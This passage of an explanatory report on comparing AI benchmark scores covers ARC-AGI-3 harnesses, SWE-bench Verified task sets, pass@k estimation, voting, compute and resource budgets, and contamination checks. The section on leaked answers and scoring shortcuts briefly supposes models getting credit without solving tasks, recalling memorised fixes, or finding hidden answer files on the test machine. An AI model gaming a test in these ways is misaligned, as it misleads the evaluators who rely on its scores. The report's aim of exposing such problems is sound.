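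More reasoning effort generally raised scores on the Standard harness, but Astra scored 35.2% with none and only 17.5% with low effort. OpenAI's explanation of Sol's troubles suggests a possible reason. With reasoning switched off, a model can only think in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, it can do some of that thinking privately, and the harness discards it. If this is right, the harness lowered Astra's score because of where the model did its thinking, but this is only a guess, since these are single runs and ARC Prize doesn't explain the dip.

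The harness also matters for comparisons with people. ARC Prize reports that Astra, using the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. A headline that Astra plays more efficiently than people should specify that setup.

### Whether the Standard harness changed, and which one the results page uses

Sol's 7.8% in July and Astra's 62.7% in September are comparable only if the Standard harness stayed the same. It probably did, since the last known changes came before July. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records a new human baseline and scoring cap in April, and the prompt changed in June. In July, OpenAI described the official harness as keeping visible notes and dropping private reasoning, which is consistent with ARC Prize's September description of the Standard harness.

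It is less certain whether Sol and Astra had the same spending limit. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, yet every Astra run in the table cost more than $17,000. In June, after Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded the cap, ARC Prize said it would set a hard spending limit for each game. If Sol ran under a tighter limit than Astra, that could explain part of the 55-point improvement, though probably not most of it.

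ARC Prize promised in September to report both harnesses and label each result, and it repeats the commitment in its policy. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that a result may come from either harness. But the summary table on ARC Prize's *Results* page has a single ARC-AGI-3 column, and its text doesn't identify the harness. The column lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which is from the Provider Adapter harness, and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, which is from the Standard harness. Several news stories also paired these two scores. The table lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44%, but readers can't tell from the table alone which harness produced that score.

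For some recent models both scores are public. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported Standard scores for three of them. Combining these with the results page gives the following table. (The page's 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 must be a Provider Adapter score, since its Standard score is 81.2%.)

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
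| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's model leads in one column and OpenAI's in the other. In the Standard harness, Fable 5.2 is 31 points ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but with the Provider Adapter its lead is about a quarter of a point. A lab could accurately quote either column to support a claim about which model is best.

### The argument over a neutral interface

ARC Prize wants to measure general intelligence, by which it means the ability to handle problems that nobody prepared the system for. It argues that a sufficiently general system should be able to play these games through a plain interface, deciding for itself what to write down. People play them without special equipment, and the testing policy aims to give every test-taker, human or AI, the same procedure. A single interface also lets readers attribute a difference in scores to the models, which they can't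 do if each developer supplies its own memory system.

OpenAI argues that the plain interface tests its models in a state that its customers rarely encounter. ChatGPT and Codex use both retained reasoning and compaction, and outside developers can use them too. Its models learned to work with their earlier reasoning available and rely on it. OpenAI also says it previously traced a low score on another public benchmark to a generic harness that dropped reasoning.

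The two sides disagree mainly about whether memory belongs to the model or to the software around it. A person playing one of the games remembers what they were thinking a move ago, so the comparison with humans doesn't settle this in ARC Prize's favour. ARC Prize can reply that a model is free to write its thoughts down, and Astra did so effectively, inventing a compact notation for positions, controls and planned moves. But how readily a model thinks in its visible reply depends partly on how its developer trained it, so the same interface can suit some developers' models better than others. GPT and Gemini models wrote almost nothing under the original prompt, while other models thought aloud.

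The Decoder also reported a narrower dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older kind of API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model) that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. If it had, the July scores put OpenAI at a disadvantage that had nothing to do with a principle of neutrality. The Decoder did not settle the question.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, offered a workable rule for testing models on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. He would exclude harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He would allow general API settings that every customer can use and that the developer did not create for the benchmark. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings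 and the cost.

Retained reasoning and compaction meet that standard. OpenAI turned them on for this benchmark only after seeing a poor score, which would normally be suspicious, but its products already used both. GPT-5.5 also improved with compaction on the cyber ranges, which is further evidence that the setting helps with more than puzzle games.

However, OpenAI goes too far when it recommends that anyone comparing models rely on tests that use its preferred settings. Those settings suit OpenAI's models, but a rival's model may need different ones, and a fair comparison would have to provide them. OpenAI's own May guidance allows for this with a fixed set of standard harnesses chosen in advance, and the Provider Adapter is close to that idea.

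Customers who plan to use a developer's memory features should give more weight to the Provider Adapter score, as should safety teams that want to know what the model can do. The Standard score is more useful to people building software that must work with several providers' models through a plain interface. It also still separates the leading models, whereas their Provider Adapter scores are bunched near 100%.

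### Harnesses tuned to particular games

Chollet's rule is right to exclude custom harnesses, because a harness can get a high score regardless of the model's ability. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes an open-source harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves.

Less blatant tuning is harder to interpret. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on the whole public set, which the researchers had not been able to access. The Duke harness, one of these, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, the same model scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

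Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked from, so the harness apparently transferred very well to one new game and not at all to the other. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as clear evidence that success with an engineered harness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games, but the evidence is a little more mixed. Two games are too few to show how often each outcome occurs, but they do show that an average over a few games could make such a harness look either excellent or useless, depending on which games the tester included.

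The TR87 result also shows that Opus 4.6 could carry out a good strategy once people had supplied part of one. The model received the same kind of grid through the same API in both runs, so an inability to read the game can't explain its failure without the harness. A lab could fairly report this result as a capability of the model and harness together. It should not add the 97.1% to a table that ranks models, because the researchers supplied some of the intelligence behind the score.

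Other cases fall between a general setting and a custom solution. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which gives the model a sandbox where it can run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a navigation program, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols. Nobody gave it those programs, but the human testers had no code interpreter, so ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The Next Web mentions that Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia. How much that result reveals about Opus 5 depends on what Nvidia's engineers knew about the games when they wrote the harness.

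The line also moves over time. The ARC-AGI-3 paper predicts that developers will absorb the best general ideas from outside harnesses into their own models. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which researchers first added around a model and which later became part of OpenAI's o1. Every model may do by default next year what a tester bans as outside help this year, which is a good reason to date the harness rules as well as the scores.

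### How large the effects are on other benchmarks

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case because its games are long and its scoring rule squares inefficiency. Epoch AI has collected figures from more ordinary benchmarks.

| What changed | Benchmark | Model | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | SWE-bench Verified | Kimi K2 Thinking | Up to 15% |
| Harness | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 | Up to 11% |
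| API | tau-bench | A MiniMax model | 23 percentage points |
| API | SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI models | Up to 3% |
| Prompt and temperature | GPQA Diamond | gpt-oss | Averages from 74% to 80%, within noise |

In the first two rows, the same harness change affects two models differently, so labs can't correct for a harness by adding or subtracting a standard amount. Epoch AI finds that the effect tends to be larger for weaker models, which means a poor shared harness may exaggerate a strong model's lead over a weak one.

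The API figures come from the developers themselves. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, compared its own API with Chat Completions, the widely used format that OpenAI introduced. Both companies have an interest in persuading customers to use their preferred interface, so outside confirmation would help. Still, a large effect is plausible on tau-bench, where the model has to hold a long conversation with a simulated user. If Chat Completions drops the model's reasoning between turns, as the official ARC-AGI-3 harness did, the model would lose track in much the same way.

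Prompt wording seems to matter much less on simple tests. Public versions of GPQA Diamond differ in whether they ask for step-by-step thinking, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. Yet their scores in the table differ by at most six points, which is no more than Epoch AI saw when it repeated the test with a single implementation. A lab that used a sensible prompt on a multiple-choice test has little reason to worry about its exact wording.

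A lab shouldn't assume the same for agents. A prompt for a long task may specify which tools the model has, when it should stop, or whether its notes will carry over to the next step. Epoch AI warns that changing this prompt can have a large effect on the results, and the silence of the GPT and Gemini models in ARC-AGI-3 shows how.

### A procedure for choosing

A lab can turn all this into a short procedure.

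1. Write the claim as a sentence before running anything. "Our system can fix most of these bugs" is a claim about capability. "Our model is better at fixing bugs than Lab B's" is a ranking of models.
2. For a ranking, pick one shared harness and prompt, preferably from someone who makes neither model. Try it on practice tasks first and read the transcripts to make sure it doesn't break one of the models, for example by discarding its reasoning. If each provider needs different settings, choose them by a common rule, such as the defaults in its own products, before the scored run.
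3. For a capability claim, use the best harness available for each system. Do any tuning on other tasks, then freeze the harness before testing. Describe what it does for the model and whether customers can get it.
4. If the two methods give a different order or noticeably different gaps, publish both sets of scores, with the harness in each column heading.
5. After changing a shared harness, re-run the older models that will stay in the table. If that costs too much, re-run one from each developer and put the remaining old scores in a separate column.

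The launch post completes only part of the third step for Lab A and Lab B. It compares 80.1% with 77.0%, but each score comes from the lab's own harness. Lab A also left out 23 tasks, which is a separate problem. Suppose Lab A now runs both models on all 500 tasks in a harness that neither lab wrote. Its own model solves 362 tasks (72.4%), and Lab B's solves 378 (75.6%).

| Model | Its own lab's harness | Shared harness |
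|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 80.1% (382 of 477) | 72.4% (362 of 500) |
| Lab B | 77.0% (385 of 500) | 75.6% (378 of 500) |

Lab A can still say that its system solved 80.1% of the tasks it counted, but that figure no longer supports a claim that its model is the better programmer, because the model came second when both models used the same software. Customers should look mainly at the column for the software closest to what they plan to use.

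Lab A might then read the transcripts and discover that the shared harness drops its model's private reasoning after each command. Lab A could reasonably repair the harness and run both models again. Suppose its model then solves 389 tasks (77.8%) and Lab B's solves 383 (76.6%). Lab A should publish both the original and repaired results and explain the repair, because it looked for a fault only after its model came second.

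## Matching task sets, attempts and computing budgets

Two models can run in the same harness and still take different tests if their testers count different tasks or allow different numbers of attempts or different amounts of computing.

### The changing rules of SWE-bench Verified

Until September 2025, OpenAI reported scores on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The *o3-mini system card* describes these as the tasks OpenAI had validated on its own infrastructure. Anthropic could run 489 when it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, 2025) and moved to the full set with Claude 4 (*Introducing Claude 4*). The number of trials (complete passes through the tasks) and the use of reasoning have changed too.

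| Model | Tasks in the main score | Trials averaged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini with tools | 477 | 4 | On |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 500, with 11 it couldn't run counted as failures | Unstated | Off |
| o3 and o4-mini | 477 | 4 | On |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 500 | Unstated | Off |
| GPT-5 at launch | 477 | Unstated | High effort |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | 5 | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | 25 | On |
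| Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | 5 | Maximum effort |

Google averaged 10 trials for Gemini 3. The number of trials affects only how precise a score is, so an average over 5 trials can be compared with an average over 25. The other two columns matter more. For example, Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with reasoning off and Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, so the change in score reflects both the new model and the use of reasoning.

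Even the term pass@1 has had two meanings within one document. For o3-mini with tools, OpenAI averaged the results of four tries at each task. For models in an older harness called Agentless, it allowed five tries at each task and averaged only those that produced a non-empty patch (a set of code changes). A model that submitted two correct patches, one wrong patch and two empty ones would score 67% on that task under the Agentless rule and 40% under a plain average. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* repeats both rules and labels both sets of results pass@1.

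### What omitted tasks can hide

OpenAI's omissions affected GPT-5's reported score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported 74.9% on 477 tasks. A month later, *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) announced that OpenAI had fixed its infrastructure and would now report on all 500. GPT-5 scored 72.8% on the full set, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding*. The new GPT-5-Codex scored 74.5%, which was 1.7 points better, but anyone who compared it with GPT-5's earlier 74.9% would have thought it slightly worse.

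The change also affected comparisons with Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4 had scored 72.5% on all 500 tasks. GPT-5's lead was 2.4 points with the old score and 0.3 points with the new one, which is one or two tasks. (Opus 4 had reasoning off and GPT-5 had it on high, so even the smaller gap doesn't come from matched conditions.)

Readers can work out the most that omitted tasks could change a score. If a model solves s tasks out of the m that a lab ran, and the full benchmark has N tasks, its score on the full benchmark must lie between s/N, if it fails every omitted task, and (s + N − m)/N, if it solves them all. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that the model's score falls from 54.6% to 52.1% if the 23 omitted tasks count as failures. The upper figure would be about 56.7%.

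Lab A solved 382 of 477 tasks, so its score on all 500 would be between 76.4% (382/500) and 81.0% (405/500). Lab B's 77.0% is inside that range. Lab A's model would need to solve at least four of the 23 missing tasks to finish ahead.

Lab A's model would probably lead on the full task set, but the lead might be small. If only the task set changed between GPT-5's two scores, GPT-5 solved about 7 of its 23 extra tasks, or roughly 30%, compared with 75% of the rest. The tasks that are hard to run may also be hard to solve, or a few may still have been unreliable. If Lab A's model also solved about 30% of the tasks Lab A omitted, it would lead by less than a point. If it solved 80% of them, as it did with the others, it would lead by about three points.

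Labs can avoid this guesswork by publishing the result for each task. Anthropic listed the 11 tasks it couldn't run, and OpenAI listed 23. Four tasks are on both lists, so both labs could run 470 of the 500 tasks. Anyone could rescore both labs' models on those 470 if the labs had also published which ones each model solved.

If a lab can't run some tasks and has no rival results to match, its headline score should count those tasks as failures. Anthropic did this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's main result, where counting the 11 tasks it couldn't run as failures turned 63.7% of 489 into about 62.3% of 500. However, it reported a second result, 70.3% with a more elaborate method, on the 489 tasks alone. On those same tasks, the method's advantage is 6.6 points (70.3 minus 63.7), but a reader who subtracted 62.3 from 70.3 would get 8.

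Benchmark owners also change their tasks over time. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a 2026 update, removed eight tasks and fixed 19. Every model in the latest generation had solved two of the removed tasks on all five tries. Dropping tasks like these slightly lowers every model's score, although no model has got worse. The project now numbers its versions so that testers know what to do with old results. If the first number changes, they must rerun the models; if the second changes, they can regrade saved work; if the third changes, the old scores still stand. A lab should print the full version number beside the benchmark's name.

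### Counting several attempts

Pass@1 can come from one attempt per task or from many. With several attempts, the tester calculates the share that succeeded on each task and averages those shares. Extra attempts make the score more precise but don't raise it on average. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 runs of individual SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that pass@1 from a single trial varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the trial. The standard deviation between trials was more than 1.5 points. If it were 1.5 points, the average of five trials would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and the average of 25 would have one of 0.3.

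Publishing only the best trial raises the reported score. If trial scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five will typically be about 1.7 points above the average. Taking the best attempt at each task separately, as pass@k does, would raise the score much more.

To estimate pass@k, a tester makes n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, and counts the c that succeed. The standard unbiased estimator for that task is

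pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a (and is zero if b is larger than a). The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. Suppose a model succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10 and the tester wants pass@4. There are 210 ways to choose four attempts from ten, and 35 of them include only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 35/210, or 83%. The benchmark's pass@k is the average of these estimates over all its tasks.

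With few attempts, putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average. If the true success rate is 30%, pass@4 is 76%, but a tester who made four attempts and used this method would get 61% on average. The unbiased estimator would average 76%.

It is also impossible to work out pass@k from a benchmark's pass@1, because pass@k depends on how the successes are spread across tasks.

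| How a model's chances are spread | Pass@1 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% on every task | 30% | 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% |
| 60% on half the tasks, none on the rest | 30% | ½ × (1 − 0.4⁴) = 49% |

Extra attempts help the model in the top row on every task, but make no difference on half the tasks for the model in the bottom row. A lab that has only a rival's pass@1 therefore can't convert that score to pass@4 to compare it with its own. It has to run the rival's model several times or use pass@1 for both models.

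Pass@k is a realistic measure if the user can recognise a success. An attacker can keep trying until a break-in works and will know when it has, but a programmer usually can't tell which of four plausible patches would pass a set of hidden tests. OpenAI says it prefers pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified because a real software engineer has to write the change without seeing the tests.

### Voting and selection

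A system can also make many attempts and submit a single answer. In majority voting, which OpenAI calls consensus, the system submits the most common answer. This requires answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Code patches rarely match word for word, so coding systems more often use a judge model to rank the attempts and pick one.

Voting helps when a model's most common answer is right and hurts when it isn't. Suppose a model always answers a question with either the right answer or one particular wrong answer. If it is right 60% of the time, a vote among five attempts will be right about 68% of the time. If it is right 30% of the time, the vote will be right only about 16% of the time. Pass@5 would be higher than the single-attempt success rate in both cases.

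For its "high compute" results on SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic ran several attempts in parallel and threw out patches that broke the project's visible tests. A scoring model then chose among the rest without using the hidden tests.

| Model | Single attempt | Several attempts and a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (489 tasks) | 63.7% | 70.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% |

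Anthropic's high-compute method added 6.6 to 7.5 points. This is a legitimate result for the whole system because the procedure doesn't require knowing the answers. But the scoring model was internal, and Anthropic didn't specify how many attempts it allowed, so a customer couldn't have bought the same performance or calculated its price. GPT-5's launch score of 74.9% was above Opus 4's single-attempt score but below its high-compute score, so the ranking of the two models depended on which Opus 4 score was used.

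News reports can also mix methods. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, an article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared three scores on GPQA Diamond. Claude's 84.8% used parallel attempts, Grok 3 beta's 84.6% used a majority vote among 64 attempts, and the article describes o3-mini's 79.7% only as a high-effort score. Claude and Grok might well have been ahead with one attempt each, but we can't tell from these scores.

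### OpenAI's scores on the AIME

The AIME is a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. Every answer is a whole number, which makes it easy to choose an answer by a vote among several attempts. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the o1 model's score on the 2024 exams varied by 19 points depending only on how the system used its attempts. It scored 74% with one attempt per question, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts.

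When OpenAI (2025) launched o3 and o4-mini, it moved to the 2025 exams, cut the vote from 64 attempts to 8, and gave the models a Python interpreter. Both models scored 100% with voting. Voting added little, since o4-mini already scored 99.5% with one attempt and o3 scored 98.4%. OpenAI later reported scores without Python of 92.7% for o4-mini and 88.9% for o3, so Python added about 7 and 10 points, respectively, if nothing else changed between the two posts.

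OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* later reported that GPT‑5 scored 94.6% on the 2025 exams without tools. This was a record for a model without tools, but about five points below o4-mini's score with Python. OpenAI rightly warned readers not to compare scores achieved with tools to scores achieved without them. A table should also put the two kinds of score in separate columns, because people often copy a number without the warning.

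### Budgets for tokens, steps and time

A model that has run out of budget fails a task in the same way as one that can't do it, at least as far as most scorers are concerned. OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which models attacked simulated networks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. (OpenAI doesn't specify whether 59% is a relative gain or a number of percentage points. From a starting score of 40%, the first would give about 64% and the second 99%, so labs should always name the unit.)

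A safety team that stopped testing at 10 million tokens could have seriously underestimated what the models could do. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, OpenAI recommends describing it as performance under that budget or as a lower bound. The maximum test budget should be what a credible attacker could afford.

Some limits barely affect scores. On tau-bench, which simulates customer service, Anthropic raised the maximum number of steps from 30 to 100 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most runs still finished in under 30 steps and only one took more than 50, so a limit of 60 would have given almost the same score. On SWE-bench Verified, allowing a context of 256,000 tokens raised o4-mini's solve rate by about 3% and o3's by less than 1%. Labs can show whether a limit affected a result by reporting how many of each model's runs reached it.

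Testers should distinguish a model's failures from those of the service running it. Epoch AI found that some companies hosting open models returned empty replies or refused requests because too many had arrived at once. In an experiment on these hosts, it retried each question up to three times after an error and scored it as a failure if the errors continued. For its published benchmark results, it normally resolves such errors before reporting a score. Retrying after a server error is fair if every model gets the same treatment, but testers must count a retry after a wrong answer as a second attempt.

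### The machine that runs the test

Coding agents install software and run programs, so they also need memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how these resources affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of each for every task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks at six resource levels, ranging from the strictest, where the system shut down any task environment that exceeded the recommended amount even briefly, to one with no cap.

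Without a cap on resources, the model scored 6 points higher and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%. Results at intermediate levels suggest that the extra resources did more than prevent crashes. With three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1%, but the score did not change by more than chance would explain, mainly because the model would have failed most of the crashed tasks anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, because the model could now use methods that needed a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

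One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python data-science packages and, under a tight memory limit, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. A tight limit therefore favours the second approach, while a generous one allows both, and neither limit is obviously correct.

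The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points, which is still more than the 1.2-point lead that Lab A's model had over Lab B's in the repaired shared harness. The labs would therefore need to confirm that both models ran on the same machines. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points until testers have documented and matched their set-ups. It has rigorously tested the effect only on its own models, but there is no obvious reason why other models would be unaffected.

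Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the resources guaranteed to each task's environment and a higher limit at which the system shuts it down. Testers can set the gap by experiment, so that it is large enough to prevent accidental crashes but small enough that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount worked. Terminal-Bench 4.0 used the same approach to set its resources, and now gives every task eight hours, which leading models rarely exceed.

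### Whether to equalise tokens, money or time

Labs usually can't give two models the same budget in every sense, because models differ in price, speed and how much text they produce. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. A shared token limit would have restricted Sonnet first. A shared spending limit would have done the same unless Sonnet's average price per token was less than about 30% of Opus's.

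Equal token budgets make sense when researchers want to know which of two closely related models reasons more efficiently. They are a poor basis for comparing different developers' models, which may divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Equal spending limits are better for buyers, but prices change, so a lab should report the date, the prices it used and the token counts readers need to recalculate. Equal time limits suit work with a deadline or a person waiting, but a busy server can slow a model down. Anthropic noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, though it hasn't measured this formally.

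Cost per solved task combines the price of an attempt with its chance of success. If an attempt costs $50 and has a 5% chance of working, an attacker who keeps trying will spend $1,000 per success on average. That may be cheap for a valuable target, even though a score of 5% looks harmless. The calculation assumes that every task has the same 5% chance. If the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, more attempts at the others will achieve nothing. For the same reason, pass@k can't be calculated from pass@1 alone.

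A score at one budget can also hide which model is better at other budgets. Suppose Lab A's and Lab B's models are run in the repaired shared harness at four budgets, with one attempt per task. The earlier scores, 77.8% and 76.6%, came from runs that averaged $2 per task.

| Average spending per task | Lab A's model | Lab B's model |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 61.0% | 68.4% |
| $1 | 71.2% | 74.0% |
| $2 | 77.8% | 76.6% |
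| $4 | 80.6% | 77.2% |

Lab B's model does better at $1 per task and below, and Lab A's does better at $2 and above. Lab A could truthfully publish only the bottom row, and Lab B only the top one. A graph of all four rows would show customers where the order changes and how the return on Lab A's model diminishes. Going from $2 to $4 per task costs an extra $1,000 over 500 tasks and solves 14 more, or about $71 for each additional success.

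*SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton University, plots accuracy against token cost in this way. A dashed line marks the Pareto frontier, the best available trade-offs between cost and accuracy. A system below the line is a poor choice on these two measures, because the same money would buy better results elsewhere. OpenAI drew similar curves for o3 and its predecessor o1 on the 2025 AIME, and reported that o3 did better at every budget within the tested range. That is a stronger claim than one score for each model would support.

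If a lab can run each model only once, it should choose the budget before seeing any results and report the score with the average tokens, cost and time per task. One run per model can be enough for a comparison when the higher-scoring model used fewer resources. For example, GPT-5 scored 74.9% and o3 scored 69.1% on the same 477 tasks, and GPT-5 used 22% fewer output tokens and 45% fewer tool calls, so its higher score didn't come from using more of either. If the higher-scoring model used more resources, the lab should run at least one of the two models again at a different budget before calling the higher-scoring one better.

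## Checking for leaked answers, faulty tasks and scoring shortcuts

Two models can run the same tasks in the same harness on the same budget and still get scores that misrepresent their abilities. One may have seen the answers in training or found a way to get credit without solving the tasks, and some tasks may be nearly impossible to pass without cheating. A lab should check for these problems before it publishes a score, adjust for any it finds, and report both the original and adjusted scores.

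### Leaked answers

Contamination means that test tasks or answers were in a model's training data, or the model could find them during the test. Many developers train models on the open-source projects behind SWE-bench Verified, so a model's training data may include a bug report, the human fix and the release notes.

A lab can start with an overlap search, which splits each task into short runs of words, perhaps 13 at a time, and looks for the same runs in the training data. The lab then compares the model's score on all tasks with its score on the tasks that had no match. Suppose a model scores 78% overall and 66% on the unmatched tasks. Leaked answers could explain the drop, but the matched tasks might also be easier. An older model, trained before the tasks came out, can help separate the two explanations. If its score also drops by 12 points, the unmatched tasks are probably just harder.

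Searching the training data for benchmark text misses paraphrases, translations and code with different variable names, and outsiders can't repeat the search without access to the data. It can also miss text that gives away an answer without resembling the task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from the web framework Django whose hidden tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`. The task description didn't clearly ask for it, but GPT-5.2 recalled while reasoning that the parameter was introduced around Django 4.1. A search for the task's wording could easily have missed the release notes that mention it.

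Asking a model to reproduce task details from memory can catch some leaks that an overlap search misses, and people outside the lab can do it too. For each SWE-bench Verified task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the tests and the human fix. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to get task details out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A judge model rated how much each model revealed, and in the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for one Django task, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID.

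The published example for Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence. The model quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word, but the human fix had deleted those lines. They were still in the old version of the project, which any model can read during the test. Opus 4.5 had evidently memorised part of the project, but it may not have known the fix.

OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks showed strong signs of contamination, so readers can't work out how many points it could have added to a score. A model can pass this check and still be contaminated, because it may use what it learned without being able to recite it. When the check flags a task, the lab should drop that task for every model in the comparison, including those that couldn't reproduce it.

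### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

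| Finding | Tasks | Share of those audited |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details of implementation that a correct fix doesn't need | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total with serious faults | 82 | 59.4% |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. Another task describes one bug, but its tests cover three.

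OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass them honestly and every other task was sound, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than three percentage points above the best score at the time.

Leaked answers also help a model more when tests are faulty. A model that remembers the human fix can supply a function name or parameter that nobody could work out from the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. Some may have been lucky guesses, but leading models were only a few points apart by then, so memorized answers could easily have determined their ranking. The case for retiring the benchmark looks sound, and OpenAI's specific examples are easy to check, though the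 company had a competitive reason to drop it because Anthropic held the top score.

A lower score on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified, doesn't by itself show that a model's Verified score was inflated by leakage. Pro is also harder, with tasks that generally need larger changes to more files, so a model that had never seen either benchmark would probably score lower on it too. Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* goes too far when it compares Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9% on Verified with its 45.9% on Pro and concludes, "Half the apparent skill was leakage." If a model with no leakage scored 60% on Verified and 34% on Pro, it would lose the same share of its score (43%) as Opus 4.5 did.

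OpenAI also found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, although it was rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix. To measure how much leaked answers add to a score, a lab needs two equally hard sets of tasks, only one of which the model could have seen in training. The lab could use bugs from the same projects, some fixed before the model's training data ends and some fixed afterwards, and check with an older model that the two sets are similar in difficulty.

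### New tasks, hidden tasks and web searches

New tasks avoid much of the problem, at least for a while. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark has 68 mathematical problems with no known solution as of August 2026, so a model whose training data ends before then can't have learned one. For later models, Epoch AI can filter out the problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. Suppose ten problems have been solved by Lab A's training cutoff, and eight more by Lab B's later cutoff. Both labs should then use the 50 problems still unsolved at Lab B's cutoff, even though Lab A could justify using 58 for its own model. The comparison gets noisier as the number of problems shrinks.

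Hidden tasks last longer, and a lab can check them for leaks by comparing public and private scores, as ARC Prize does.

A model with web access may find the benchmark's answers online during the test. The lab can prevent this by turning off web access, unless the benchmark tests online research. In that case, the lab should block sites that host the benchmark, save every page the models open, and search those pages for the benchmark's name and answers. If it finds a leak, it should block the page and rerun the task for every model.

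The answer may also be on the test machine, in leftover project history or in the hidden answer files that OpenAI warns evaluators about.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, estimated that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers conflict with published evidence. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the benchmark's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer fully. The benchmark's makers later ran their own check and got 18%.

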